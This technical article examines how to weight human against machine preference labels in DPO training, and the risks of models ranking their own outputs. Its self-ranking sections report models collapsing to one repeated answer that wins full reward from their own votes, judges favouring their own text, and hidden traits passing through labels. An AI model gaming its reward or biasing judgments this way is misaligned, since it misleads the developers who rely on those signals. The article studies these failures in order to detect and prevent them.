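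Even an effective weight may not do what the developer expects. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* points out that DPO can widen the preferred response's lead over the rejected one by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. A high weight on a human correction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more likely to write the corrected version. The choice of reference model also affects how much a pair counts. *Pre-DPO* (2025) trains a model once, then uses it as the reference for a second run from the original starting point. If the first run gave a pair a lead of two points, DPO's built-in factor for that pair starts the second run at 0.88 instead of 0.5, and any source weight multiplies that higher factor.

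### Other ways to favour human pairs

Developers can also favour human pairs by sampling them more often, softening the machine labels, requiring a smaller lead on machine pairs, or training on the human pairs last. The table compares these methods in two situations. In the first, the model trains for a long time on a machine pair that no other label contradicts. In the second, a person and a machine judge each label the same comparison once and disagree.

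| Method | Uncontradicted machine pair | Final chance given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine weight of 0.2 | Effect fades | 83% |
| Human pairs sampled five times as often | Effect fades | 83% |
| Machine label softened to 60% | Lead stops at 0.4 points | 70% |
| Lead required to be 1.6 points smaller on machine pairs | Effect fades | 69% |
| Human pairs last | Fitted first, and later training may overwrite it | Close to 100% if the last stage is long |

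**Sampling.** Drawing human pairs more often has the same average effect as weighting their loss, but makes training steadier. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human pairs and 20,000 machine pairs and wants each source to supply half of the signal. With loss weights, a human pair is drawn one time in 21 and counts 20 times as much as a machine pair. If all gradients have the same length before weighting, the average squared step from one draw is 5.5 times as large as with balanced sampling. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give a one-parameter example in which the weighted run started next to the best solution and jumped to a worse one within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the best one. Large batches average out some of the variation between draws.

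The effect of oversampling fades in the same way as that of a weight, since oversampling only adds copies of existing pairs. Removing machine pairs is different, because the model no longer has to fit them. Byrd and Lipton found that removing training images from one class clearly affected the finished networks, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the effect.

**Memorization.** In the example above, the model sees each human pair 20 times for every pass through the machine pairs. It can learn incidental details of the 1,000 prompts instead of the preference behind the labels. The warning sign is that leads keep growing on the human pairs used for training while accuracy on held-out ones stalls or falls. A large loss weight carries a similar risk over many passes. In the RLTHF experiments, eight copies of each human pair worked worse than four, which is consistent with memorization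 but doesn't prove it.

The human labels can also be used to label more data. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label about 50,000 more. They used DPO to train one model on the probe's labels and another directly on the 500 pairs. The model trained on the probe's labels won more comparisons for four of five base models. For the largest, Qwen 3 14B, it won 47% and lost 29%. The advantage disappeared once direct training used 2,500 labelled pairs.

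When labels are softened, as in Constitutional AI, training stops widening the preferred response's lead at a finite value, so the discount lasts. However, if a softened machine label conflicts with a person's label, it still counts at full weight and pulls the result towards 50%. Giving the machine label a weight of 0.2 instead keeps the result closer to the person's choice.

**Margins.** A developer can subtract a required lead $m$ from $d$ inside the logistic loss, with a larger $m$ for human pairs. At large leads, this is the same as multiplying the loss by $e^m$, so an extra 1.6 points has about the same effect as a weight of 5, and that effect fades in the same way. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts the required lead for each pair and compares the effect to label smoothing, another name for softening. The resemblance is only partial, because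 a smaller required lead doesn't stop the model from becoming more certain. Under a squared loss such as IPO's, training stops increasing the lead once it reaches the required value, so setting a smaller value for machine pairs has a permanent effect.

Training on human pairs last lets their labels override earlier machine labels, but the result depends heavily on when training stops. In the one-pair example, training for 10 units of time on the judge's label and then 10 on the person's gives the person's choice a probability of 86%. With 1,000 units of each, the probability is 99.9%. A long final stage on a few human pairs also brings back the risk that the model memorizes them, and it may lose useful things it learned from the machine pairs. SSPO's schedule runs in the opposite direction, from human to machine labels.

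### Losses differ in their sensitivity to wrong labels

Galatolo and Beloucif's probe was right only 57% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF, so its labels were a good test of how losses handle errors. They compared DPO and IPO with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which uses no reference model, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. A language model judged the results. The table shows how often models trained on the probe's labels lost to models trained on the full set of original labels, across five base models. The last column counts the cases where the probe's labels won more comparisons than random labels, across the same five models and three datasets.

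| Loss | Comparisons lost to original labels, HH-RLHF | Better than random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61–67% | 13 of 15 |
| IPO | 6–45% | 3 of 15 |
| CPO | 31–61% | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 40–52% | 15 of 15 |

DPO suffered most from the probe's errors. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels, but on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO did worse with the probe's labels than with random ones for every model, which casts doubt on that conclusion. A loss can look robust because it learns little from correct labels. On HH-RLHF, the smallest model also produced broken text more often after IPO training on the original labels than on the probe's, which made the probe's labels look better. The evidence for robustness is stronger for KTO, which lost less than DPO and always did better with the probe's labels than with random ones.

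Label smoothing helped DPO. For the smallest model, smoothing of 0.4 cut losses to the original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the change came from ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, while wins rose from 17% to 25%. At that setting, training stops at a lead of 0.4 points, so the model may have avoided damage mainly by changing less.

The ranking of losses also depends on the kind of error. In Afzali and colleagues' tests with labels biased towards long answers, models trained with IPO gave shorter answers than those trained with DPO when 30% of the data was biased (372 tokens against 407), but longer ones at 50% (426 against 418). Models trained with robust DPO gave the longest answers but had the highest win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers reversed labels so that harmful answers were marked as preferred, robust DPO produced slightly less harmful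 models than plain DPO with 5% of labels reversed, and more harmful ones with 15%. Using any of these losses doesn't remove the need to check what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Steering with weighted pairs

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The developer either changes the model's instructions or alters its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes text.

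To build a steering vector from preference pairs, the developer runs the model on both responses in each pair and records the activations at one layer, $h_i^+$ for the preferred response and $h_i^-$ for the rejected one. With source weights $w_i$, the vector is

$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When the model writes a response, the developer adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at that layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is a weighted average, so its weights can't fade as they can in training. With 50 human corrections at weight 1 and 500 machine pairs at weight 0.1, each source has a total weight of 50 and contributes half of the vector. If the machine pairs have a component of 0.6 towards longer answers and the human pairs have none, the vector has a component of 0.3. If every pair had the same weight, it would be 0.55.

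The developer can undo this reduction by accident. If the wanted trait is too weak and the developer doubles $\alpha$, the push towards longer answers returns to 0.6. The size of the length component therefore matters relative to the size of the wanted one. Human and machine pairs may also contribute unequally when their total weights are equal. A human correction often changes only a few words, so the original and corrected versions may produce similar activations. If the human differences are a third as large as the machine ones, the human pairs supply only a quarter of the total magnitude. Scaling every difference to the same magnitude first would prevent this, but it would also amplify trivial edits.

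Nobody appears to have published a test of source weights in steering. The closest evidence is in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, where Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of the pairs used to build steering vectors for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. They used 800 pairs for each behaviour and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering usually still worked with 10% to 20% of the pairs corrupted, but got much worse beyond that.

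Swapping the labels on some pairs mainly shortened the vector. As with flipped labels in training data, reversing a random 20% of the pairs shrinks the average to 60% of its length but keeps its direction. A larger $\alpha$ can make up for that. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour turned the vector towards that behaviour, and often made the model show it. Using about ten times as many pairs gave similar results. A source therefore needs a lower weight only when its errors share a bias that changes the vector's direction.

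Anderson and colleagues also tried a robust average that gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. It repaired most of the damage, but when the two behaviours were similar it sometimes treated the correct examples as outliers. Like reliability weighting, it could treat 50 human corrections among 500 machine pairs as errors.

A single direction also captures only part of what people prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on the activations of a small Qwen 3 model, and the probes identified the preferred response 58% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75% on Nectar. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse backgrounds, preferred and rejected responses were further apart in a pretrained Llama model's activations than in its aligned version's. Steering vectors built from an aligned model may therefore be weakest for users whose tastes differ from those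 in its original training.

A source weight has no exact equivalent in steering through instructions. A developer can put more human than machine examples in the prompt, or tell the model to prioritize corrections, but a weight of 0.1 has no fixed meaning in an instruction. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) handles human edits more precisely, though in a small model that predicts a person's choices. After each choice, the system states in words what it has inferred, such as that the person values privacy, and the person can correct the statement. The edits set a target for the model's parameters, and a penalty with its own strength pulls the parameters towards it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, adding such edits could improve predictions of new choices. Because the penalty gives the loss a single lowest point, the strength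 assigned to the edits still affects the result after long training, although its relative influence shrinks as the person makes more choices.

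## When a model's own rankings supply most of the signal

A separate judge may be biased, but its bias usually stays the same while the model trains. In self-ranking, the model is its own judge, so what it learns in one round also changes the labels for the next.

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The same model ranks them, which produces preference pairs.
3. The model trains on those pairs, usually with DPO, and the new version returns to step 1.

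### How a small bias builds up

Let $e_t$ be the model's error after round $t$, such as how much more often than people it favours long answers. Suppose that the model repeats this error when it acts as judge and adds a further bias $b$, that the human pairs are unbiased, and that training settles on the weighted average of the two sources. If self-ranking has a share $a$ of the signal, then

$$e_{t+1} = a\,(e_t + b)$$

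The error stops changing when $e_{t+1}$ equals $e_t$, which happens at

$$e = \frac{ab}{1-a}$$

A fixed judge with the same bias would produce an error of only $ab$. The table compares the two for $b = 0.05$.

| Self-ranking's share of the signal | Error with a fixed judge | Error with self-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
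| 1 | 0.05 | grows by 0.05 every round |

When machine-ranked pairs carry a small share of the total weight, it hardly matters whether the model itself is the judge. At a share of 0.8, as with 1,000 human pairs at full weight and 20,000 self-ranked pairs at a weight of 0.2, self-ranking makes the error five times as large as it would be with a different judge. After three rounds at this share, the error is only about 0.1, half of its final value, so a short experiment can make the loop look safer than it is.

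The recursion is an illustration, and its assumption that the model repeats its whole error as a judge may be too pessimistic. A model that writes overlong answers might still rate some of them lower for it. If it passes on only a fraction $c$ of its error, the error settles at $ab/(1-ac)$. With $c = 0.5$, the error settles at 0.1 even without human pairs.

DPO can make matters worse because each round usually uses the previous round's model as its reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that a bias in that model then carries over into the next round's loss. Changing the reference also resets DPO's built-in factor to 0.5, even for pairs the model already ordered confidently, so training can push the same preference further.

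### The golden-ratio weighting

Even without bias, repeated training on a model's own output goes wrong if no new data come in, because each round adds sampling error to the last. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how much weight new data should get. In their set-up, each round uses $n$ newly collected real examples and $m$ examples generated by the previous round's model. Let $w$ be the real data's share of the signal, $k$ the ratio $n/m$, and $E_0$ the expected squared error from one round's real data alone. The error then follows

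$$E_t = (1-w)^2\,(E_{t-1} + kE_0) + w^2 E_0$$

The first term is the previous model's error plus the noise from drawing a limited number of examples from it. The second is the noise in the new real data. After many rounds the error settles at

$$E_\infty = E_0\,\frac{w^2 + k(1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}$$

which is lowest when

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}$$

At that share, the error is $w^* E_0$. With equal amounts of real and generated data, $w^*$ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, so the error is 0.618 times that of the current real data alone. Equal weights give 0.667, so weighting helps only a little. It helps much more when generated data dominate. With 20 generated examples for each real one, the best real share is 20%, which means each generated example gets 0.2 times the weight of a real one. The error is then 0.2 times that of the current real data alone, compared with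 0.51 for equal weights.

He et al. prove the result for estimating averages and, when datasets are large, for a family of models that includes logistic regression. In their simulations with 100 real examples per round, error was lowest at a share of about 0.62. They assume that the developer can't keep real data from earlier rounds, for example because of privacy rules. A developer who can keep old human pairs should do so, since pooling all the real data would eventually beat any fixed weighting of the latest batch.

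Their theory also assumes that the generated data have no systematic bias, and self-ranked pairs usually have one. Adding the bias from the earlier recursion to the noise gives an expected squared error of

$$E_\infty + b^2\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^2$$

Suppose each round has 1,000 human pairs and 1,000 self-ranked pairs, with the usual label variance of 0.25. Human pairs alone give an error of 0.00025. If the self-ranked pairs have a bias of 0.05, using the golden-ratio human share of 0.618 raises the error to 0.0011, more than four times as much. The best human share is then about 93%, which lowers the error by only 7% compared with human pairs alone. With a bias of 0.005, the golden-ratio share still cuts the error by a third. When the two sources are equally large, 0.618 is therefore a lower limit for the human share, which should be much higher even with a moderate bias. As in Dohmatob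 and colleagues' work on a single round of training, the value of the machine data depends mainly on its bias.

### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, describes the best-known early version of the loop. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, chosen because they agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt formed a pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 of these pairs and the second used 6,942, with no human pairs in either round.

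The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, and how often the model's own scores agreed with held-out human rankings.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with people | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-ranking | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

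The model seems to have become better at writing answers and slightly better at judging them. The researchers themselves also favoured the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. But the answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. Scores also fell on some knowledge tests, including ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 53.1%.

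Human data improved the model's judging more than self-ranking did. Adding the 1,630 scoring examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two rounds of self-ranking added 3 points. The researchers also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round.

A longer run a year later showed smaller gains in each round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the score rose from 6.3 to 9.4 after three rounds and slipped to 8.8 after the fourth, a drop well within the margin of error.

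During these rounds, the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by a separate model, shrank to a ninth of its original size because the worst responses improved along with the best. When the two responses are nearly identical, DPO's push towards one and its push away from the other nearly cancel, and training stalls even if the ranking is right.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by using the initial model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scored lower than the current model's worst. After four rounds, the win rate was 29.1% instead of 19.7%. They also trained a temporary "future" model in each round to supply better preferred responses, which gave a win rate of 29.4% after only two rounds. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the full method's win rate was less than a percentage point higher than that of ordinary self-rewarding.

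This remedy may have a drawback. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) also paired new responses with old ones, but they used a fixed rule instead of a judge to choose the preferred response. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round of DPO, they always preferred the latest model's response to the initial model's. When each round continued from the last model, these two traits usually grew, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, they mostly did not. The only exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the traits stopped growing after the second round.

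In Wang and colleagues' method, the model scores the responses, so a newer response doesn't win automatically. But if the model's scores favour a trait that has grown since training began, anchoring the rejected responses to the initial model keeps the chosen and rejected responses different in that trait, and training can keep amplifying it.

### Collapse on questions with a right answer

Some self-ranking methods use a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and attempts that reach the most common answer rank above the rest. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model this way, with 32 attempts per problem, and measured its accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems.

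At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third and hardest, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward from its own votes jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which made every vote unanimous.

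*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions. After 846 training steps, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all its attempts at each question agreed.

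Voting rewards the answer the model is most confident in, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. This makes the model more reliable if that answer is usually correct, but more certain of a mistake if it is wrong.

For a model to end up giving one answer to every question, learning on one problem must also affect the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that this happened when the number of problems exceeded a threshold. The self-assigned reward then rose to its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not. Models that started out confident enough never collapsed. The threshold may explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they trained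 on only 30 problems.

Random errors can also make training fail when a model learns from its own judgments. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a 2025 study of rewards that a model assigns to itself, added artificial errors to the rewards during training. More noise lowered the best accuracy the model reached, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Averaging over many labels therefore protects less against random errors in this setting, because an early error can change the model that produces the later labels.

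However, a collapse doesn't prove that the rankings were at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though the task hadn't changed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that training dynamics can cause such a collapse even when the reward model is sound.

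### Self-preference and related models

A judge might favour text that it or a related model wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding to familiar features of the text.

Other studies find no general rule about whether judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models generally favour model-written text but detected no extra preference for their own. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that, on tasks with checkable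 answers, when strong judges favour their own answers, it is mostly because those answers are right. Comparing a judge with a panel, as the medical study did, is also an imperfect test, because the panel may have its own biases.

Familiarity explains at most part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were about equally predictable to a judge. Among the most predictable texts, self-preference remained clear on a coding benchmark but was barely visible on a health one. On both benchmarks, self-preference grew with answer length.

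Using a different judge doesn't remove the problem if the two models are related. "Preference leakage" occurs when a model is judged by the model that supplied its training data, or by a close relative of that model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured the models they had helped to train in most of the combinations tested, most strongly when those models were small. Small models may learn mainly surface features, such as format, that the judge then recognises. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that in a simple comparison, a real difference in quality can look like bias towards a model family.

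In basic self-ranking, a model compares two responses it wrote itself and will tend to pick the more typical one, because it prefers familiar text. Training then makes typical responses more common. A preference for its own text can't decide between two responses it wrote, but it becomes a direct problem when the model compares its own answer with a human correction, which is less familiar. A developer should therefore never let the model in training re-rank pairs that people have corrected.

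### Length, style and loss of variety

Biases in style can grow even when a separate reward model does the ranking. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which DPO training on a reward model's labels made answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 longer, with more bold text and more paragraphs. When a model ranks its own answers, the next judge would already have acquired this style. Answers also grew longer in the self-rewarding experiment, which fits that pattern, but they would also have grown longer if they had become better and fuller.

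There is less evidence on flattery. Roe and colleagues included sycophancy among their traits but tested it only with supervised training, where most traits faded or stayed the same. The best evidence that flattery can spread through preference pairs is still the OLMo 3 case, in which a rule supplied the labels and there was no loop.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for the loss of variety. It treats repeated self-training as a chain of learners, each learning from the one before. Under assumptions about how the models learn, the chain steadily amplifies their initial biases. Wang and colleagues' experiment produced a mild loss of variety, with near-identical responses, and Shafayat and colleagues' produced an extreme one, with a single repeated answer.

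A growing trait doesn't always make the output more uniform. In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, the range of likely continuations at first increased as superstitious optimism grew, and narrowed only in runs where the text also became much less coherent. An automatic judge can also miss a decline in quality. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores fell only a little, although by the fourth round the average sentence had become much shorter and the writing repetitive.

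### Traits passed on through labels alone

The labels can carry a trait even when no response refers to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the model acted as judge, with an instruction saying that it loved a particular animal. For each list, they compared each continuation's probability under the judge with and without that instruction. The continuation whose probability rose most with the instruction became the preferred response, and the one that rose least became the rejected response.

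After DPO on these pairs, they asked the first model about its favourite animal in 50 ways and compared it with a model trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The model with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is no better than chance.

A second round strengthened the effect for all three animals under supervised training on the preferred lists, but weakened it for all three under DPO. The effect was much weaker when the judge stated in words which of two responses was better, as most judges do. When the judge's bias came only from the instruction, the trait did not transfer in the expected direction. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that ordinary self-ranking will amplify one.

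*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a more standard training method. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt against others by the same model. In 17 of 48 experiments, the model's preference shifted reliably towards the judge's animal. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites, the shift disappeared.

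They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The judge's scores still reflected its favourite animal, but the strings it favoured did not change the trained model's preference. Self-ranking lacks this protection because the judge and the trained model are the same. Their method also transferred less benign traits, from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. As in the OLMo 3 case, reviewers would find no wrong label in the number pairs, since no list of numbers is better than another.

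### Keeping the loop useful

Self-ranking has produced real gains, and most of its failures occurred when a model had no outside reference for many steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for the loop, but it defines a response's reward as the model's own log-probability for that response. Training therefore favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. This is useful when the likely answer is right, but the reward doesn't measure whether people would agree with it.

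The case for relying on a model's own rankings is strongest for tasks with checkable answers, because a test or a known solution can confirm some of the rankings and the model's most common answer is often correct. Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems. They could select these without knowing the correct answers by keeping the problems on which the model's attempts agreed most. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), voting accuracy stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased versions of each question, but fell sharply with ordinary voting. Even so, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when votes can replace verification, describes the question as unsettled.

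Freezing the judge stops the feedback loop. The error in the recursion then stays at $ab$, which is 0.05 even without human pairs. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by collecting the starting model's votes once and using them throughout. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.

The judge can also be a separate model. Wang and colleagues replaced self-ranking with AutoJ, a model trained to evaluate answers. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter model judging its own answers, and the 13-billion version did clearly better. A judge from another model family would reduce the risk of hidden traits, though it may share other models' general preference for model-written text.

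The objection to a frozen judge is that, as the model improves, the judge stops giving useful feedback and the model learns to exploit its weaknesses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports this argument as the motivation for Meta-Rewarding, which trains the judge as well. The same model writes answers, judges them and judges its own judgments. But this adds another layer of self-ranking without any new information about what people want. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls it an open question whether training a verifier on its own output removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

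Fresh human pairs address both problems, because they can update the judge and pull the model back towards people's preferences. These pairs also need to compare responses from the current model. If the model has started to write answers three times as long as before, old pairs contain few answers of that length. Restarting each round from the initial model, as Roe and colleagues did, is a further safeguard, because the bias can then pass between rounds only through the pairs.

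None of these experiments varied the share of human pairs in a self-ranking loop, so the prediction that the error grows as $a/(1-a)$ is untested, and developers can't use it to choose a safe share. The formula is still a reason for caution about lowering the human share when it is already small. Going from 20% to 10% human pairs more than doubles the predicted error, while going from 80% to 70% adds less than 0.01 at a bias of 0.05.

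### What held-out human pairs can reveal

In the example with a self-ranking share of 0.8, the judge at first picks the long answer 5 percentage points more often than people do. The gap grows to 9 points in the second round, 12 in the third and eventually 25. A fixed judge would keep the gap at 5 points, so a widening gap is the clearest sign of feedback. With 200 human pairs per round and 75% agreement, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a developer could miss the change after one round but would see it over several.

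If the same model evaluated its own answers, its standard would have shifted along with them, so the scores could keep rising. The table lists the problems each kind of evaluation would probably reveal.

| Problem | Fresh human pairs | Evaluation by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Growing preference for long answers | Judge and people increasingly disagree | Missed, because long answers score higher |
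| The same wrong answer to every question | People reject most answers | Missed, because every attempt agrees |
| Preferred and rejected responses become alike | People report more ties | Partly visible, as the score gap shrinks |
| A hidden trait passed on through labels | Missed unless a prompt brings it out | Missed |

The human pairs must contain the current model's responses. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of responses from an older dataset, so the rise in agreement to 81.7% doesn't show how well the model judged its own much longer answers. Developers should measure overall agreement and also compare how often people and the judge choose the longer answer, the more flattering one, or the one with more formatting.

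Developers can detect some warning signs without a judge by tracking the length of answers and sentences, the number of different answers to the same question, and the model's distance from its starting point. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, that distance rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. They also found that holding out 1% of the hardest training set, with correct answers, was enough to stop training close to peak accuracy.

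Reusing the same held-out set weakens the check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on examples from 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. A developer who uses human pairs to adjust the judge or decide when to stop therefore needs a second set, untouched until the end, to test whether the loop worked.

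## Recording where each comparison came from

A training program can weight pairs by source only if each pair has a provenance tag that identifies its source. The program also needs these tags to subtract a judge's bias, protect human corrections or set human pairs aside for testing. Methods that estimate reliability from the labels themselves can run without tags, but they can't distinguish a bias that most labels share from a real preference.

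A tag that records only "human" or "machine" is too coarse, because each covers labels with different biases, which a developer may want to weight differently. "Human" would cover a person who rewrote a response, clicked on the better of two, agreed with a ranking already on the screen, or asked a chatbot. Labels tagged "machine" could come from a strong judge, from the trained model ranking its own answers, or from a rule that prefers the larger model's response, as in part of OLMo 3's data.

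### A worked record

The table shows an invented record for a question about baking bread. The judge preferred a long answer, and a person later overturned that ranking.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Written by a user, 2 March |
| Response A | Model 7, checkpoint 3, 410 words |
| Response B | Model 7, checkpoint 2, 150 words |
| Machine ranking | A preferred, probability 80%, 4 March |
| Judge | Judge version 2.1, instructions version 5, A shown first |
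| Reason for human check | Random audit of 1 pair in 100 |
| Human ranking | B slightly preferred, 9 March |
| Annotator | Number 212, reports using no language model |
| Machine ranking visible to annotator | No |
| Later correction | None |

The program trains on B as the winner and gives the pair the weight for human pairs, but the record keeps both labels. If the person's choice had overwritten the judge's, the pair would look like any other human pair, and the developer would lose evidence that version 2.1 may favour long answers. The bias correction of Xia and colleagues and the mixing method of Miranda and colleagues both require the two labels. The correction also uses the identity of the model that wrote each response.

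The judge's prompt matters as well as its version, since changing the prompt alone affected the trained model's summaries in the Google study. The reason a person checked a pair also matters, because it affects how many unchecked pairs that pair represents. A pair checked in a random audit represents about 100 unchecked pairs, but the number is unknown if a reviewer picked the pair because it looked suspicious.

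Annotators who see the machine judge's ranking first may simply accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studies this with crowdworkers on subjective tasks, where a suggestion has the most room to sway them. Suppose annotators working alone would agree with the judge 75% of the time. If they accept the displayed ranking without thinking a quarter of the time and otherwise choose as they would alone, agreement rises to 81%, and a judge bias of 13 percentage points looks like one of 10. This makes the judge seem better than it is, and developers can't correct for it unless they recorded what the annotators saw.

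### Storing the origin and computing the weight

The dataset should record where each label came from, and the training program should look up the weight when a run starts, because a good weight changes as the number of machine pairs grows. The developer can then update the weight by changing one number in a settings file. If the dataset stores only a weight of 0.2, or if someone applied the discount by copying every human pair five times, the developer has to rebuild the dataset, which may be impossible if nobody kept the original.

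The same lookup lets a developer act on new evidence about one judge. If an audit shows that version 2.1 favours long answers, the developer can lower the weight of that version's labels without changing the others. Each training run then has to save the weights it used, because the dataset no longer contains them. The tags need little storage. At 500 bytes per record, tags for the 26 million pairs in the Skywork-Reward-V2 training set would take up 13 gigabytes.

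### How tags disappear

Merging datasets is the simplest way to lose the tag that records a comparison's source. Preference datasets have different fields, and a program that combines them may keep only the fields they share, usually the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Relabelling can leave the tag in place but make it false. When Liu and colleagues reversed labels that had failed their checks, the new labels came from their screening models, regardless of where the old ones came from.

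UltraFeedback is a machine-labelled dataset that can be mistaken for a human-labelled one. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) explain in *DPL* that it has no explicit human preference labels and instead uses scores from models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of pairs, so a version that records only a winner and a loser omits these ties as well as the source of the labels.

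Lee and colleagues describe the labelled set in SSPO, a method that moves weight from labelled pairs to unlabelled responses, as "human-annotated" when they set out the theory. In their main experiments, they took that set from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. The wording may describe how they expect others to use the method, and it doesn't change the win rates they measured. But the experiments don't show how well SSPO works when a few human pairs anchor a large amount of machine-labelled data. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the results, so any preferences it shares with GPT-4 could have raised the scores. Lee and colleagues warn that labels from language models risk a feedback loop.

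### Raters who use language models

A tag can also be wrong from the start, because a paid rater may hand the work to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language-model use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

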